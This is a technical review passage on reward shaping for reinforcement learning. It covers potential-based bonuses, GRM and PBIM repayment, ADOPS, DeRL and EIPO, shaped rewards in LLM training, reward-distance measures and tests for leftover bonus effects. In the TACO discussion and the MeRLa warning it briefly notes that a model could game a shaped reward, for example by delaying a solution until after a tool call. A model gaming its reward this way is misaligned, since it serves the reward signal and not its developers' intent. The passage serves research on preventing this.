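*Generalised reward matching* (GRM), which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduces, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. A matching function m_{t,i} gives the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

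$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} m_{t,i}\,\frac{F_i}{\gamma^{\,t-i}}.$$

The fractions subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no bonus can be subtracted before the agent has received it. The version the researchers tested subtracts each bonus D steps later, or on the last step if the episode ends sooner. PBIM is the case where D is at least as long as the episode.

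The following table applies both methods to five invented bonuses with γ = 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bonus | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.51 |
| PBIM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −3.32 | 0 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 1 | −0.61 | −0.56 | 1 | −1.11 | 0 |
| GRM, delay 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.23 | 0.38 | −1.11 | 0 |

The last bonus of 0.5 disappears because the agent would have to repay it at once.

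To see why the optimal policy doesn't change, suppose the agent has completed three steps under PBIM. By step 4, its debt is 1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9², or about 1.99. PBIM will cancel any further bonus in full, so every available action leads to the same future bonus total of −1.99. Prolonging the episode doesn't change this total, because the debt grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it.

This argument holds only if the episode ends and the bonus doesn't depend on later actions. ICM and RND bonuses meet the second condition. Bonuses for *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent will have over its future, don't meet it. A bonus that the trainer rescales by its average over a finished response, as Sun and colleagues appear to do, also fails because each later token changes the bonuses of earlier ones.

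*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also proves that GRM can reproduce every potential-based bonus that meets its condition for preserving the optimum. A designer who builds such a potential by hand is therefore also choosing when to offset each bonus, even if the formula looks different.

### Repayment in small worlds and long games

Forbes and colleagues explain that a bonus can encourage exploration even when a later deduction always cancels it, because the agent receives the bonus immediately but takes longer to learn about the deduction. Once the agent's value estimates are accurate, the bonus no longer favours any action.

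One test of PBIM used DoorKey-8×8, the world with a key, a locked door and a goal, and gave a bonus for positions that the agent had seldom visited in the current episode. In the comparison with the largest bonus, agents trained without one hardly ever reached the goal. Agents with the plain bonus converged after 6.1 million training steps and then took 62 steps on average to reach the goal. PBIM agents converged after 1.3 million training steps and took 51 steps to reach the goal. This was still not optimal, since GRM agents with a delay of ten steps took only 38.

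The successful PBIM agents used a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before calculating the final correction that cancels them. In the original version, an agent receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and one large penalty at the end, so it can at first learn that late states are bad, even though the goal is usually among them. Without normalisation, PBIM agents did not converge in either of the settings with the higher discount factor.

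PBIM helped less in an easier setting. Agents with a small plain bonus converged after 1.5 million steps, normalised PBIM agents after 1.7 million, and agents without a bonus after 3 million. The PBIM agents ended up slightly more efficient than those with the plain bonus, needing 36.4 steps against 37.3, but agents without a bonus needed only 35.9. The researchers suggest that in an easy task an agent can learn that the bonus is worthless before it has finished using the bonus to explore.

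*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* uses a cliff-walking task to test whether repayment protects an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. The shortest route along the cliff edge to the goal takes 13 moves. Agents without a bonus found this route after about 500 episodes, while agents with a plain RND bonus took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. In the final test, GRM agents with a delay of one step took the shortest route every time, as did agents without a bonus. Normalised PBIM agents learned about as quickly, but some of their final policies took slightly longer routes.

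The evidence that repayment speeds up learning on harder cliffs is weak. On a grid 50 squares long, Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM agents scored better than agents without a bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable route. In the later paper's version of that test, agents without a bonus eventually did about as well as the best agents with one.

PBIM failed completely on Montezuma's Revenge. The same research group tested it for *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, with one run each of the normalised and original versions, and neither agent ever earned a reward. Both almost immediately learned to stand still on every step. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so the final repayment could multiply the earliest bonuses by

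$$\frac{1}{0.99^{4500}} \approx 4\times 10^{19}.$$

The researchers found penalties of roughly this size in their logs. DoorKey episodes last at most 640 steps, so at γ = 0.995 the factor 1/γ^N reaches only about 25. PBIM is therefore a reasonable choice when this factor is small, and a designer can calculate it before training.

A shorter delay avoids the explosion, and a delay of one step worked best for GRM on this game. But in ten runs each, both the normalised and original versions scored significantly worse than plain RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). With a delay of one step, the agent receives the current bonus minus slightly more than the previous one, so it gains when novelty rises and loses slightly more when novelty falls back. This may leave too little incentive to keep exploring in a game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart.

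### Repayment without a discount

Language-model training usually has no discount, so the amount subtracted at the last token to cancel the earlier bonuses is just their sum. If a response has 4,500 tokens and each token before the last gets a bonus of 0.01, that amount is 44.99. PBIM at γ = 0.99 would subtract more than 10¹⁹.

However, without a discount, subtracting the bonus by the end of the response cancels it in any method that scores whole responses, such as GRPO. Suppose two responses to the same prompt have base scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and the second gets a novelty bonus of 0.2. Without the subtraction, their totals are 1.0 and 1.1, so training favours the second. With it, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, the same as without a bonus, so the network trained to measure novelty has no effect.

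A bonus that is later subtracted in full can still influence PPO through its critic. Suppose a novel token receives a bonus of 0.2, and the same amount is subtracted at the last token of the response. At first, the critic doesn't predict the subtraction, so the novel token looks 0.2 better than it is and training makes it more likely. Once the critic has learned to predict the subtraction, its estimate immediately after the novel token falls by 0.2, and the token's extra advantage disappears. This effect occurs only if PPO relies partly on the critic's predictions. If PPO uses the full return after each token, that return already includes the subtraction, so the bonus cancels from the start.

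Taking the bonus back later therefore makes it safe for a language model, because it then influences training only while the critic's estimates are wrong. A developer who uses GRPO and wants lasting exploration needs another source for it, such as a separate exploring policy.

### Correcting the bonus with value estimates

*Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS) leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which actions look better than average. It needs separate value estimates for the base reward and the bonus. Let V(s) be the expected base return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the expected base return after taking action a there. Let V_b(s) be the expected future bonus from s. The difference between the state's combined value and the action's combined value is

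$$\Omega = \big[V(s)+V_b(s)\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+F+\gamma V_b(s')\big].$$

ADOPS replaces the bonus F with

$$F' = \begin{cases} F + \min(0,\;\Omega-\varepsilon) & \text{if } Q(s,a) < V(s),\\[2pt] F + \max(0,\;\Omega) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s),\end{cases}$$

where ε is a very small positive number. If an action is worse than the policy's average under the base reward, its combined value must stay below the average too. If the action is at least as good as the average under the base reward, its combined value must not fall below the average.

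Suppose a state has a base value V of 1.0 and a bonus value V_b of 0.5, for a combined value of 1.5. One action has a base value of 0.9 and leads to 0.8 in bonuses, for a combined value of 1.7. It is worse than average at the task but looks better than average overall, so ADOPS reduces its bonus by just over 0.2. Another action has a base value of 1.1 but leads to only 0.1 in bonuses, so ADOPS raises its bonus by 0.3 to bring its combined value up to 1.5. A third action has a base value of 1.1 and leads to 0.7 in bonuses. Its combined value of 1.8 is already above 1.5, so ADOPS leaves its bonus unchanged.

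ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. It can also preserve bonuses that subtracting them later would cancel. For instance, a bonus equal to the base reward doubles every reward, so it doesn't change the optimum. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proves that GRM cannot produce such a bonus, because the future total of any GRM bonus doesn't depend on the agent's next action.

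The guarantee for ADOPS depends on an assumption about the learning algorithm, because comparing each action only with the average doesn't correctly rank the better-than-average actions. Suppose a second policy differs from the current one in a single action in a single state. The current policy is *unstable* if its action looks worse than average under the second policy, while the second policy's action looks at least as good as average under the current one. The proof assumes that training never settles on an unstable policy, which seems reasonable if the agent keeps trying both actions. In that case, any mixture of the two policies favours the action with the higher base value.

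That preference can be extremely weak, though. ADOPS may raise the better action's value exactly to the average and lower the worse one's to ε below it. The researchers set ε to 10⁻⁷, far smaller than the usual error in a neural network's value estimates. A potential-based bonus, by contrast, preserves the difference in value between the actions.

The other half of the rule also depends on accurate critics. If the average base value is 1.0 but the critic estimates it at 1.2, ADOPS treats an action worth 1.1 as worse than average and may reduce its bonus. Before the agent finds any reward, an ideal base critic estimates zero value for every state and action, so every action counts as at least average. ADOPS can then only raise bonuses, which brings actions that lead to less novelty than average up to the average and removes some of the incentive to explore.

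The researchers therefore also tested ADOPES, which multiplies the correction by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent starts with the plain bonus and ends with the corrected one, whereas PIES agents end with no bonus.

In 20 runs per method on Montezuma's Revenge, all the ADOPS variants averaged a higher final score than plain RND, and the difference was significant for ADOPES (p = 0.038). Every variant also did significantly better than PIES (p < 0.0001). A version of ADOPES that started with half the usual bonus learned fastest, which fits the earlier sign from the PIES runs that the default weight was too high.

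ADOPES's advantage over PIES is convincing for Montezuma's Revenge. Its advantage over RND is less certain, because a p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence when the researchers compared many pairs of methods. A higher score also can't confirm that ADOPES preserves the optimum, since nobody knows the game's optimal policy. The researchers could test that directly on the small grids, where the shortest route is known.

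ADOPS suits projects that already train separate critics for the two rewards. A GRPO developer would have to add both critics, and the base critic would have to predict a reward model's final score from unfinished text.

### Separate policies and adjustable weights

DeRL avoids shifting the optimum by training two policies. One explores with the bonus, and the other learns from the resulting experience using only the base reward. The developer keeps the second policy. Because its objective excludes the bonus, a badly chosen weight or decay schedule cannot change which policy is optimal for it.

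In experiments in two sparse-reward environments, DeRL was less sensitive to the bonus's scale and speed of decay than agents that used a single policy, and it reached the same returns with less experience. Decay speed mattered less because DeRL's second policy was trained without the bonus and had nothing to unlearn. A bad schedule can still affect the data, because the second policy relies on the first to find the rewards.

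The main difficulty is *distribution shift*. The second policy learns from actions another policy chose, and may have little data on the actions it would choose. Suppose the exploring policy takes an action 1 per cent of the time and the second policy would take it 90 per cent of the time. A standard correction gives each example of that action a weight of 90. After ten such steps, the weight is 90¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, so one lucky episode could dominate training.

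Penalising differences between the two policies reduced this instability in DeRL. But the penalty works against the purpose of having two policies, because the explorer can't explore as freely if it must stay close to the other one. The offline retraining that Mark and colleagues tested has a similar problem. For a large language model, a second policy also adds substantially to the cost of training.

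EIPO adjusts the weight of the bonus instead. In the idealised version, it looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{R+F}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi'),$$

where J_R is the base return and J_{R+F} is the return with the bonus. The constraint allows only policies that are already optimal for the base reward, so the bonus can do no more than choose among them. A policy trained on the base reward alone provides the comparison in practice. If the policy with the bonus falls behind it, EIPO gives the bonus less weight. If the bonus is not costing any base return, EIPO allows it more.

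EIPO brought consistent gains across 61 Atari games. This is useful evidence because Taïga and colleagues had found that bonus weights tuned on Montezuma's Revenge did not transfer well to other games. EIPO sets the weight automatically, which removes some of that tuning.

However, the comparison policy may not be optimal. In a game where it never finds a reward, its return is zero, so any policy that earns at least zero satisfies the constraint. The agent is then free to explore, but it can also pursue the bonus forever without finding the task reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes that EIPO has no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policies and needs extra networks and optimisation steps. EIPO is a practical choice for a developer who wants good scores across many tasks and can accept an approximate constraint.

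### Potentials for text

In language-model training, a potential-based bonus is better suited to assigning credit than to encouraging novelty. A natural potential is a prediction of the final reward-model score from the text so far. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 for the prompt, then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 after the first three tokens. The fourth token ends the response, which scores 0.9. With a potential of zero at the end, the rewards for the four tokens are

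$$0.3,\quad 0.2,\quad -0.1,\quad 0.9-0.6=0.3.$$

They add up to 0.7, which is the final score minus the prompt's potential of 0.2. Every other response to the prompt also receives its own score minus 0.2, so the optimal policy is the same, but a critic-based method gets feedback on each token.

A developer can also divide the finished response's score among its tokens, for example in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. If the shares add up to the original score, the total reward is correct, but each token's share may depend on later tokens. Suppose two endings to the same opening both lead to a score of 1. With the first ending, the opening receives 0.9 and the ending 0.1, while with the second these shares are reversed. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come at or after it, so it credits the first ending with 0.1 and the second with 0.9, although the complete responses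 are equally good. Basing each potential only on the text so far avoids this problem.

#### The potential of a finished response

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents a method called MeRLa that adds a learned term to the reward model's score. Chu breaks the term into differences between the potentials of successive prefixes and concludes that it doesn't change the optimal policy. Without discounting, however, those differences add up to

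$$\varphi(x,y)-\varphi(x),$$

which is the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. MeRLa doesn't set the first of these to zero, so the total differs between responses. Chu's proof sketch correctly notes that the total depends only on the initial and terminal states, but then treats it as independent of the policy. In text generation, the terminal state is the response that the policy has written.

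MeRLa also penalises the learned term for departing from the potential-based form. This penalty does not protect the optimum, because any fixed bonus on text already has that form if the potential of the finished response is unrestricted.

The training objective confirms that the term is not neutral. Chu trains it to help distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. A neutral term would be the same for both and cancel when the method compares their scores. In Chu's experiments, the term has a weight of 0.3 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.004. A difference of 0.1 in the term therefore multiplies the odds between two responses at the optimum by e^(0.3 × 0.1/0.004), or about 1,800.

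A Llama 3 model trained with MeRLa had a length-controlled win rate of 90.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 84.3 per cent for ordinary GRPO. A neutral term would have cancelled within each GRPO group, so any gain from the learned term came from changing the objective. The new objective may be better, but developers should evaluate MeRLa as a second reward model, including for reward hacking.

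#### Bonuses for useful tool calls

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The trainer gets a provisional answer from the model before and after a tool call. An automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no valid answer. The bonus is the second score minus the first, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a correct one earns 2.

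The paper's appendix describes this as a potential-based bonus, with the correctness of the provisional answer as the potential. For the guarantee to hold, the bonus would also have to subtract the second potential when the response ends, which TACO doesn't require. The first potential is also a problem because the trainer measures it after the model has begun reasoning, so the prompt alone doesn't determine it.

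As a result, two responses with the same correct final answer can earn different bonuses. The bonus is 0 if the model already had the right answer before the tool call, and 2 if the tool corrected a wrong one. With a bonus weight of 0.15, the second response's reward is 0.3 higher before normalisation. In principle, the model could earn more by delaying the solution until after it has used the tool.

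TACO does resist the opposite trick, writing the answer early, because this raises both provisional scores equally and leaves their difference unchanged. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, training accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5 per cent with the sum and 72.0 per cent with the full method. The difference is clearly a better bonus than the sum, but it could still change the optimum.

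Normalisation moves TACO further from the theorem's conditions. The trainer normalises the bonus within each group of eight responses, then removes it from responses where the tool made the answer worse. Suppose one call made the answer worse and has a bonus of −2, while the other seven changed nothing and have a bonus of 0. After normalisation, the harmful call has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have 0.38 each. TACO then removes the −2.65 but keeps the seven positive advantages. It still penalises the harmful call separately for its wrong final answer, but the normalised bonus no longer adds up as a potential-based bonus must. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument doesn't guarantee invariance for the complete method.

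#### Frozen and changing potentials

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how much of a response remains. If k tokens remain, the target is −(1 − γ^k), which lies between −1 and 0 and rises towards 0 as the response nears its end. They suggest using the prediction as a potential, set to zero when the response is finished. The bonus then rewards tokens that bring the end closer, but does not favour short responses overall.

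This proposal satisfies the terminal condition. The authors also recommend freezing the network during policy training and using the same discount for the bonus and the base return. The second recommendation is easy to miss because the length model has its own discount. Suppose the length model was trained with γ = 0.999 and its predictions are accurate from the first token onwards. If the developer uses that γ in the bonus but leaves the policy's return undiscounted, a 1,000-token response earns a total bonus about 0.36 higher than a 100-token response, so the bonus favours longer responses. Setting the bonus's discount to 1 removes this difference, whatever discount the length model was trained with.

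The length predictions seem informative. When Zhang and colleagues used them to guide a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's output, its score for matching requested lengths rose from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100. But they did no reinforcement learning with the proposed bonus, so there is no evidence yet that it helps training.

They warn that the usual guarantee no longer applies directly if the length model changes along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026) take a more permissive view in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, citing Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials. The two positions are compatible if the trainer changes the potential only between responses. But every update to the potential makes the critic's old predictions slightly wrong. If the potential depends on the policy's own network, Bahrpeyma's caution about enlarging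 the task also applies. Freezing the potential avoids both problems.

Müller and Kudenko's method uses preferences in a potential without making them the objective. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from a robot task and labels which is closer to success. A second network learns from these comparisons and gives each state a potential between 0 and 0.9, with zero for terminal states. The reward for completing the task is 1, so the agent still gets a positive reward for reaching the goal after the bonus subtracts the previous state's potential. When the potential is updated, the trainer recomputes the bonuses for all stored experience.

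Mistakes in these comparisons can slow the robot's learning but cannot change which policy is optimal, so a small, less accurate model is good enough. This works because the task has its own reliable reward for success. In RLHF, the base reward is itself a model of people's preferences, and even a perfect potential does not correct that model's errors.

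## Testing a trained agent for leftover effects

Testing whether an old bonus still affects an agent's behaviour requires a comparison, because the agent's final scores and training settings cannot show this. Comparing the rewards takes the fewest resources and needs no training. Control runs take far more, but one set can be used for several tests. Continued training and human judging require additional resources.

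### Comparing the rewards

Two rewards can look very different and still have the same optimal policies, for example when one is the other plus a potential-based bonus. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

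where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. A high potential at s′ raises the reward for entering s′ and lowers the rewards for leaving it, and the averages in the formula make these effects cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

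Suppose an agent can stay in state A or B or move between them, and receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays in B, with γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B, either on its own or as part of a potential-based bonus with a potential of 3/0.9 at B. Each cell below gives the reward and then its standardised value.

| Move | Base reward | With plain bonus | With potential-based bonus |
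|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 → −0.225 | 0 → −1.05 | 0 → −0.225 |
| A to B | 0 → 0.225 | 3 → 1.05 | 3 → 0.225 |
| B to A | 0 → −0.725 | 0 → −0.05 | −3.33 → −0.725 |
| Stay in B | 1 → 0.725 | 1 → 0.05 | 0.67 → 0.725 |

The potential-based bonus disappears, so its distance from the base reward is 0. With the plain bonus, the correlation is 0.34 and the distance is 0.57. The plain bonus also changes the optimal policy, because moving back and forth yields more reward than staying in B.

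The distance can be above zero even when the optimal policy hasn't changed. In this example, the optimal policy changes once the plain bonus exceeds about 2.11, but the distance doesn't jump there. It is 0.45 for a bonus of 2 and 0.48 for a bonus of 2.2. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the return an agent can lose, which here is 320 times the distance. Since the best possible return is 10, the limit is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.03.

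The distance also depends on which moves the calculation includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It gives more reward near a remote spot than at the goal and matches the true reward everywhere else. Its distance from the true reward was below 0.001 on moves made by an expert policy, because the expert never went near the spot, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A bonus given only in rarely visited states could be missed in the same way, so the sample should include moves by the agent that trained with the bonus.

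EPIC's comparison includes impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward's values for these moves are arbitrary because no training data covers them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to keep to moves that are possible or nearly so. On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on two learned rewards had true returns of 82 and 33. EPIC wrongly ranked the second reward as closer to the true reward, with distances of 0.182 and 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064. DARD works poorly where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

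Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, tie the distance to one particular environment. Their main version replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where V is the expected return of a fixed policy, and then rescales the results before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. It also gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Across randomly generated environments with 32 states, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD.

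STARC's weakness is that V has to be estimated in large environments. On a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-based variant of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. For comparison, reversing the sign of the reward gave 1.7. A developer can measure this error by adding a random potential-based bonus to the base reward and calculating the distance between the two rewards, since the true distance is zero.

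Missing data causes similar trouble for EPIC. In an eight-state example, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*) standardised rewards that differed only by random potentials. The standardised reward for one move should have been the same every time, but its standard deviation rose from 0 when the sample contained every move to 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing.

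Any fixed bonus on text can be written as a difference of potentials, so a reward distance that removes all such differences can miss the bonus entirely. Only the bonus's total over a response matters, so one proposal is to compare the total base and shaped scores of several responses to the same prompt. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) similarly judges learned rewards by how they rank whole trajectories, because training a policy on each reward would take too much compute.

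But correlation ignores the scale of the bonus, which matters under a KL penalty. A bonus equal to the base score has a correlation of 1 with it, yet in the earlier two-response example with β = 0.05, that bonus would raise the better response's probability from 88 to 98 per cent. For a language model, the spread of the total bonus across responses to the same prompt, divided by β, is therefore a better guide to the bonus's effect than correlation.

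All of these distances compare reward functions, so once the bonus weight is zero, the distance between the shaped and base rewards is zero, whatever habits the agent has kept. The distances are still useful for comparing the reward model from a run with a bonus to the one from a control run, since a bonus can affect which preference data the run collects.

### Control runs and how many are enough

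A control run has to use the same starting model, prompts, reference policy and amount of compute as the tested run, and differ only in the bonus. It should also get the same tuning. If a developer tries 20 bonus weights and keeps the best, but runs the control once with default settings, the search alone could produce a difference.

Both runs need a common measure because raw rewards are not comparable between runs trained on different rewards, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compared agents trained on five different rewards and found that their average training reward correlated poorly with an independent performance score. For leftover effects, the natural measure to start with is the base reward without the bonus.

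Suppose the developer compares each model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and wants to detect a difference between win rates of 50 and 52 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of independent comparisons needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800,$$

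where 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss near 50 per cent. A difference of 5 points needs only about 1,570. Comparing the two models directly is more efficient, because 4,900 comparisons in total are enough to detect a win rate of 52 per cent for one over the other. Ten responses to one prompt are not independent, so they count for less than single responses to ten prompts.

But this calculation shows only whether two particular models differ. Training again with another random seed produces a different model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, it takes 16 runs per arm to detect a 5-point difference, 44 to detect a 3-point difference, and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

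With one run per arm and 9,800 comparisons for each, the difference in win rates has a standard error of about 0.7 points from scoring and about 7 points from the seeds. More comparisons reduce only the scoring error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated training runs, changing only the seed, and found a smaller gap between the two kinds of error. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark, which was ±3.4 points.

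Few projects can afford 99 runs. *Focal Reward* (2026), for instance, could not repeat all of its training runs with several seeds because of the cost. A practical compromise is to train five runs per arm on a smaller model and one pair at full size. With the same seed variation, the five smaller runs per arm can detect a difference of roughly 10 points. They may not predict the full-size results, but they at least show how much results vary between runs.

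To show that a bonus left no effect, a developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. For a limit of 2 points and two models that are truly equal, this check takes about 10,700 comparisons per model. Making the same claim about the training method would take about 107 runs per arm.

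Controls are least informative on tasks where the agent most needed the bonus. If a control never finds the task reward, its behaviour doesn't show what the agent would have learned without the bonus.

### When equal scores hide different policies

A bonus can change which of several equally good responses a policy favours without changing its average score, so the developer has to compare behaviour as well as scores.

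Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, made such a comparison on five MiniGrid maps. These are small grid worlds that reward the agent only when it succeeds, and more if it finishes sooner. The researchers looked for maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they would have a baseline.

The researchers trained agents with PPO, either without a bonus or with one of three: a state-count bonus of 1/√n, a bonus for the policy's entropy, or the curiosity bonus ICM. They tested each bonus alone and with GRM, which preserves the optimum by subtracting each bonus later in the episode. They ran each of the seven versions ten times on every map. They tuned the bonus weight by hand for each map and method and did not decay it, so the study measures the effects of bonuses that are still active.

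The length of training is unclear because the paper gives it as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places. The listed settings of 16 parallel environments, 128 frames per rollout and 1,000 rollouts multiply to 2.05 million frames.

The bonuses helped on some maps and hurt on others. On DoorKey-8×8, most agents with a bonus reached the best reward, about 0.95, sooner than those without. Two of the ten runs without a bonus failed, lowering the average for that group to 0.78, and two runs with the plain entropy bonus also failed. GRM delayed success on this map. In an empty 16×16 room, the state-count and entropy bonuses sped up learning slightly, and the GRM versions did as well as the plain ones or better. Both entropy versions and ICM with GRM were unstable late in training.

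In FourRooms, where the start and the goal change position, all agents trained with a bonus scored lower on average than those without one, except those given the entropy bonus with GRM. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Agents without a bonus again failed in two runs out of ten. Agents with the plain state-count bonus or either version of ICM succeeded in all ten, while those with the plain entropy bonus settled on a poor policy. With GRM, the state-count and entropy bonuses each led to a policy close to the best one in only seven runs. On the largest map, DoorKey-16×16, only agents with the state-count bonus succeeded, in four runs without GRM and six with it.

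To compare behaviour, the researchers ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten random layouts per map and counted the steps spent on every square. They defined *policy divergence* as

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big|S_{(i,j)} - S'_{(i,j)}\big|,$$

where S and S′ are the counts for square (i, j) with and without the bonus, and N is 5,000. Identical counts give 0, and agents that never use the same squares give 2. Half of D is the share of steps spent in different places, so a divergence of 0.40 means 20 per cent of the steps. The averages were as follows, without DoorKey-16×16, where most versions never learned the task:

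| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| State count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM lowered the divergence in only five of the twelve comparisons, and the overall average was 0.60 with it and 0.59 without. A shifted optimum probably does not explain the divergences under GRM. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that training was too short for the guarantee to take effect.

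Another possibility is that any two agents differ this much. The study does not report the divergence between runs that both lacked a bonus, so it gives no baseline for judging the 0.59. In the empty room, many routes earn more than 0.9, and two agents without a bonus could easily settle on different ones. On DoorKey-8×8, two of the ten runs without a bonus failed, so 36 per cent of the possible pairs of those runs contain one success and one failure. If those pairs had a divergence of 1.5 and all other pairs had none, the average would be 0.53, higher than any value in the DoorKey column.

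Agents with high divergence can behave well or badly. In the empty room, agents with the plain entropy bonus had a divergence of 0.77 because they nearly always took the best route, while agents without a bonus sometimes took a slower one. In RedBlueDoors, agents with the same bonus had a divergence of 0.99. They learned to reach the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one.

One proposed fix for the missing baseline is to calculate the divergence between every pair of runs, then subtract the average for same-arm pairs from the average for different-arm pairs. To check whether chance could explain the result, the developer can shuffle the labels "bonus" and "control" among the runs and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. This test needs at least four runs per arm to reach the 5 per cent level, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in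 only ten distinct ways, which makes 10 per cent the lowest possible p-value.

For language models, the developer can compare response length, variety and format on the same prompts. A broader measure is the average of log(π₁/π₂) over responses sampled from model 1, which estimates the KL divergence between the two models. Two control runs again provide the baseline. The developer needs about 3,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a habit that appears in one response per thousand.

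### Looking for the bonus in the model's probabilities

Comparing behaviour can show that two language models differ, but not whether they differ in the direction that the bonus favoured. For a model trained with a KL penalty, the formula for the optimal policy suggests a more specific test, which is also a proposal. Without a bonus, the optimal policy's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), equals r/β minus a constant for the prompt. The developer can therefore collect several responses to each prompt and fit the equation

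$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = c_x + a\,r(x,y) + b\,B(x,y),$$

where c_x is a separate constant for each prompt and B is the total bonus that the response would have earned at full weight. At the optimum without a bonus, a is 1/β and b is zero. If the bonus is still on with weight w, b is w/β at the optimum. Multiplying b by β therefore gives the bonus weight that would produce the same pattern.

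Suppose β is 0.05 and the reference policy gives four responses equal probability:

| Base score | Bonus | Optimum without bonus | Tested model | Tested model's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 44.0% | 23.7% | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 44.0% | 64.4% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.0% | 3.2% | −2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.0% | 8.7% | −1.05 |

A base score 0.1 higher raises the log-ratio by 2, so a is 20, as expected. With the base score unchanged, a bonus of 0.2 raises the log-ratio by 1, so b is 5. Multiplying b by β gives 0.25, so the model behaves as if a quarter of the bonus were still on. The average base score is 0.988 in both columns of probabilities, so comparing average scores would not reveal this effect.

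A real model never fits the equation exactly, and b can differ from zero for reasons unrelated to the bonus. The developer should therefore fit the same equation to control runs and compare the coefficients. Several details can distort the result:

- **Unfinished training.** Before the model reaches its optimum, the log-ratio need not rise in a straight line with the base score. If novel responses also tend to score higher, the bonus term can absorb part of the curve.
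- **Length.** Long responses often have both larger log-ratios and larger bonus totals. Adding length to the equation separates the two, but it also hides a bonus that worked by making responses longer.
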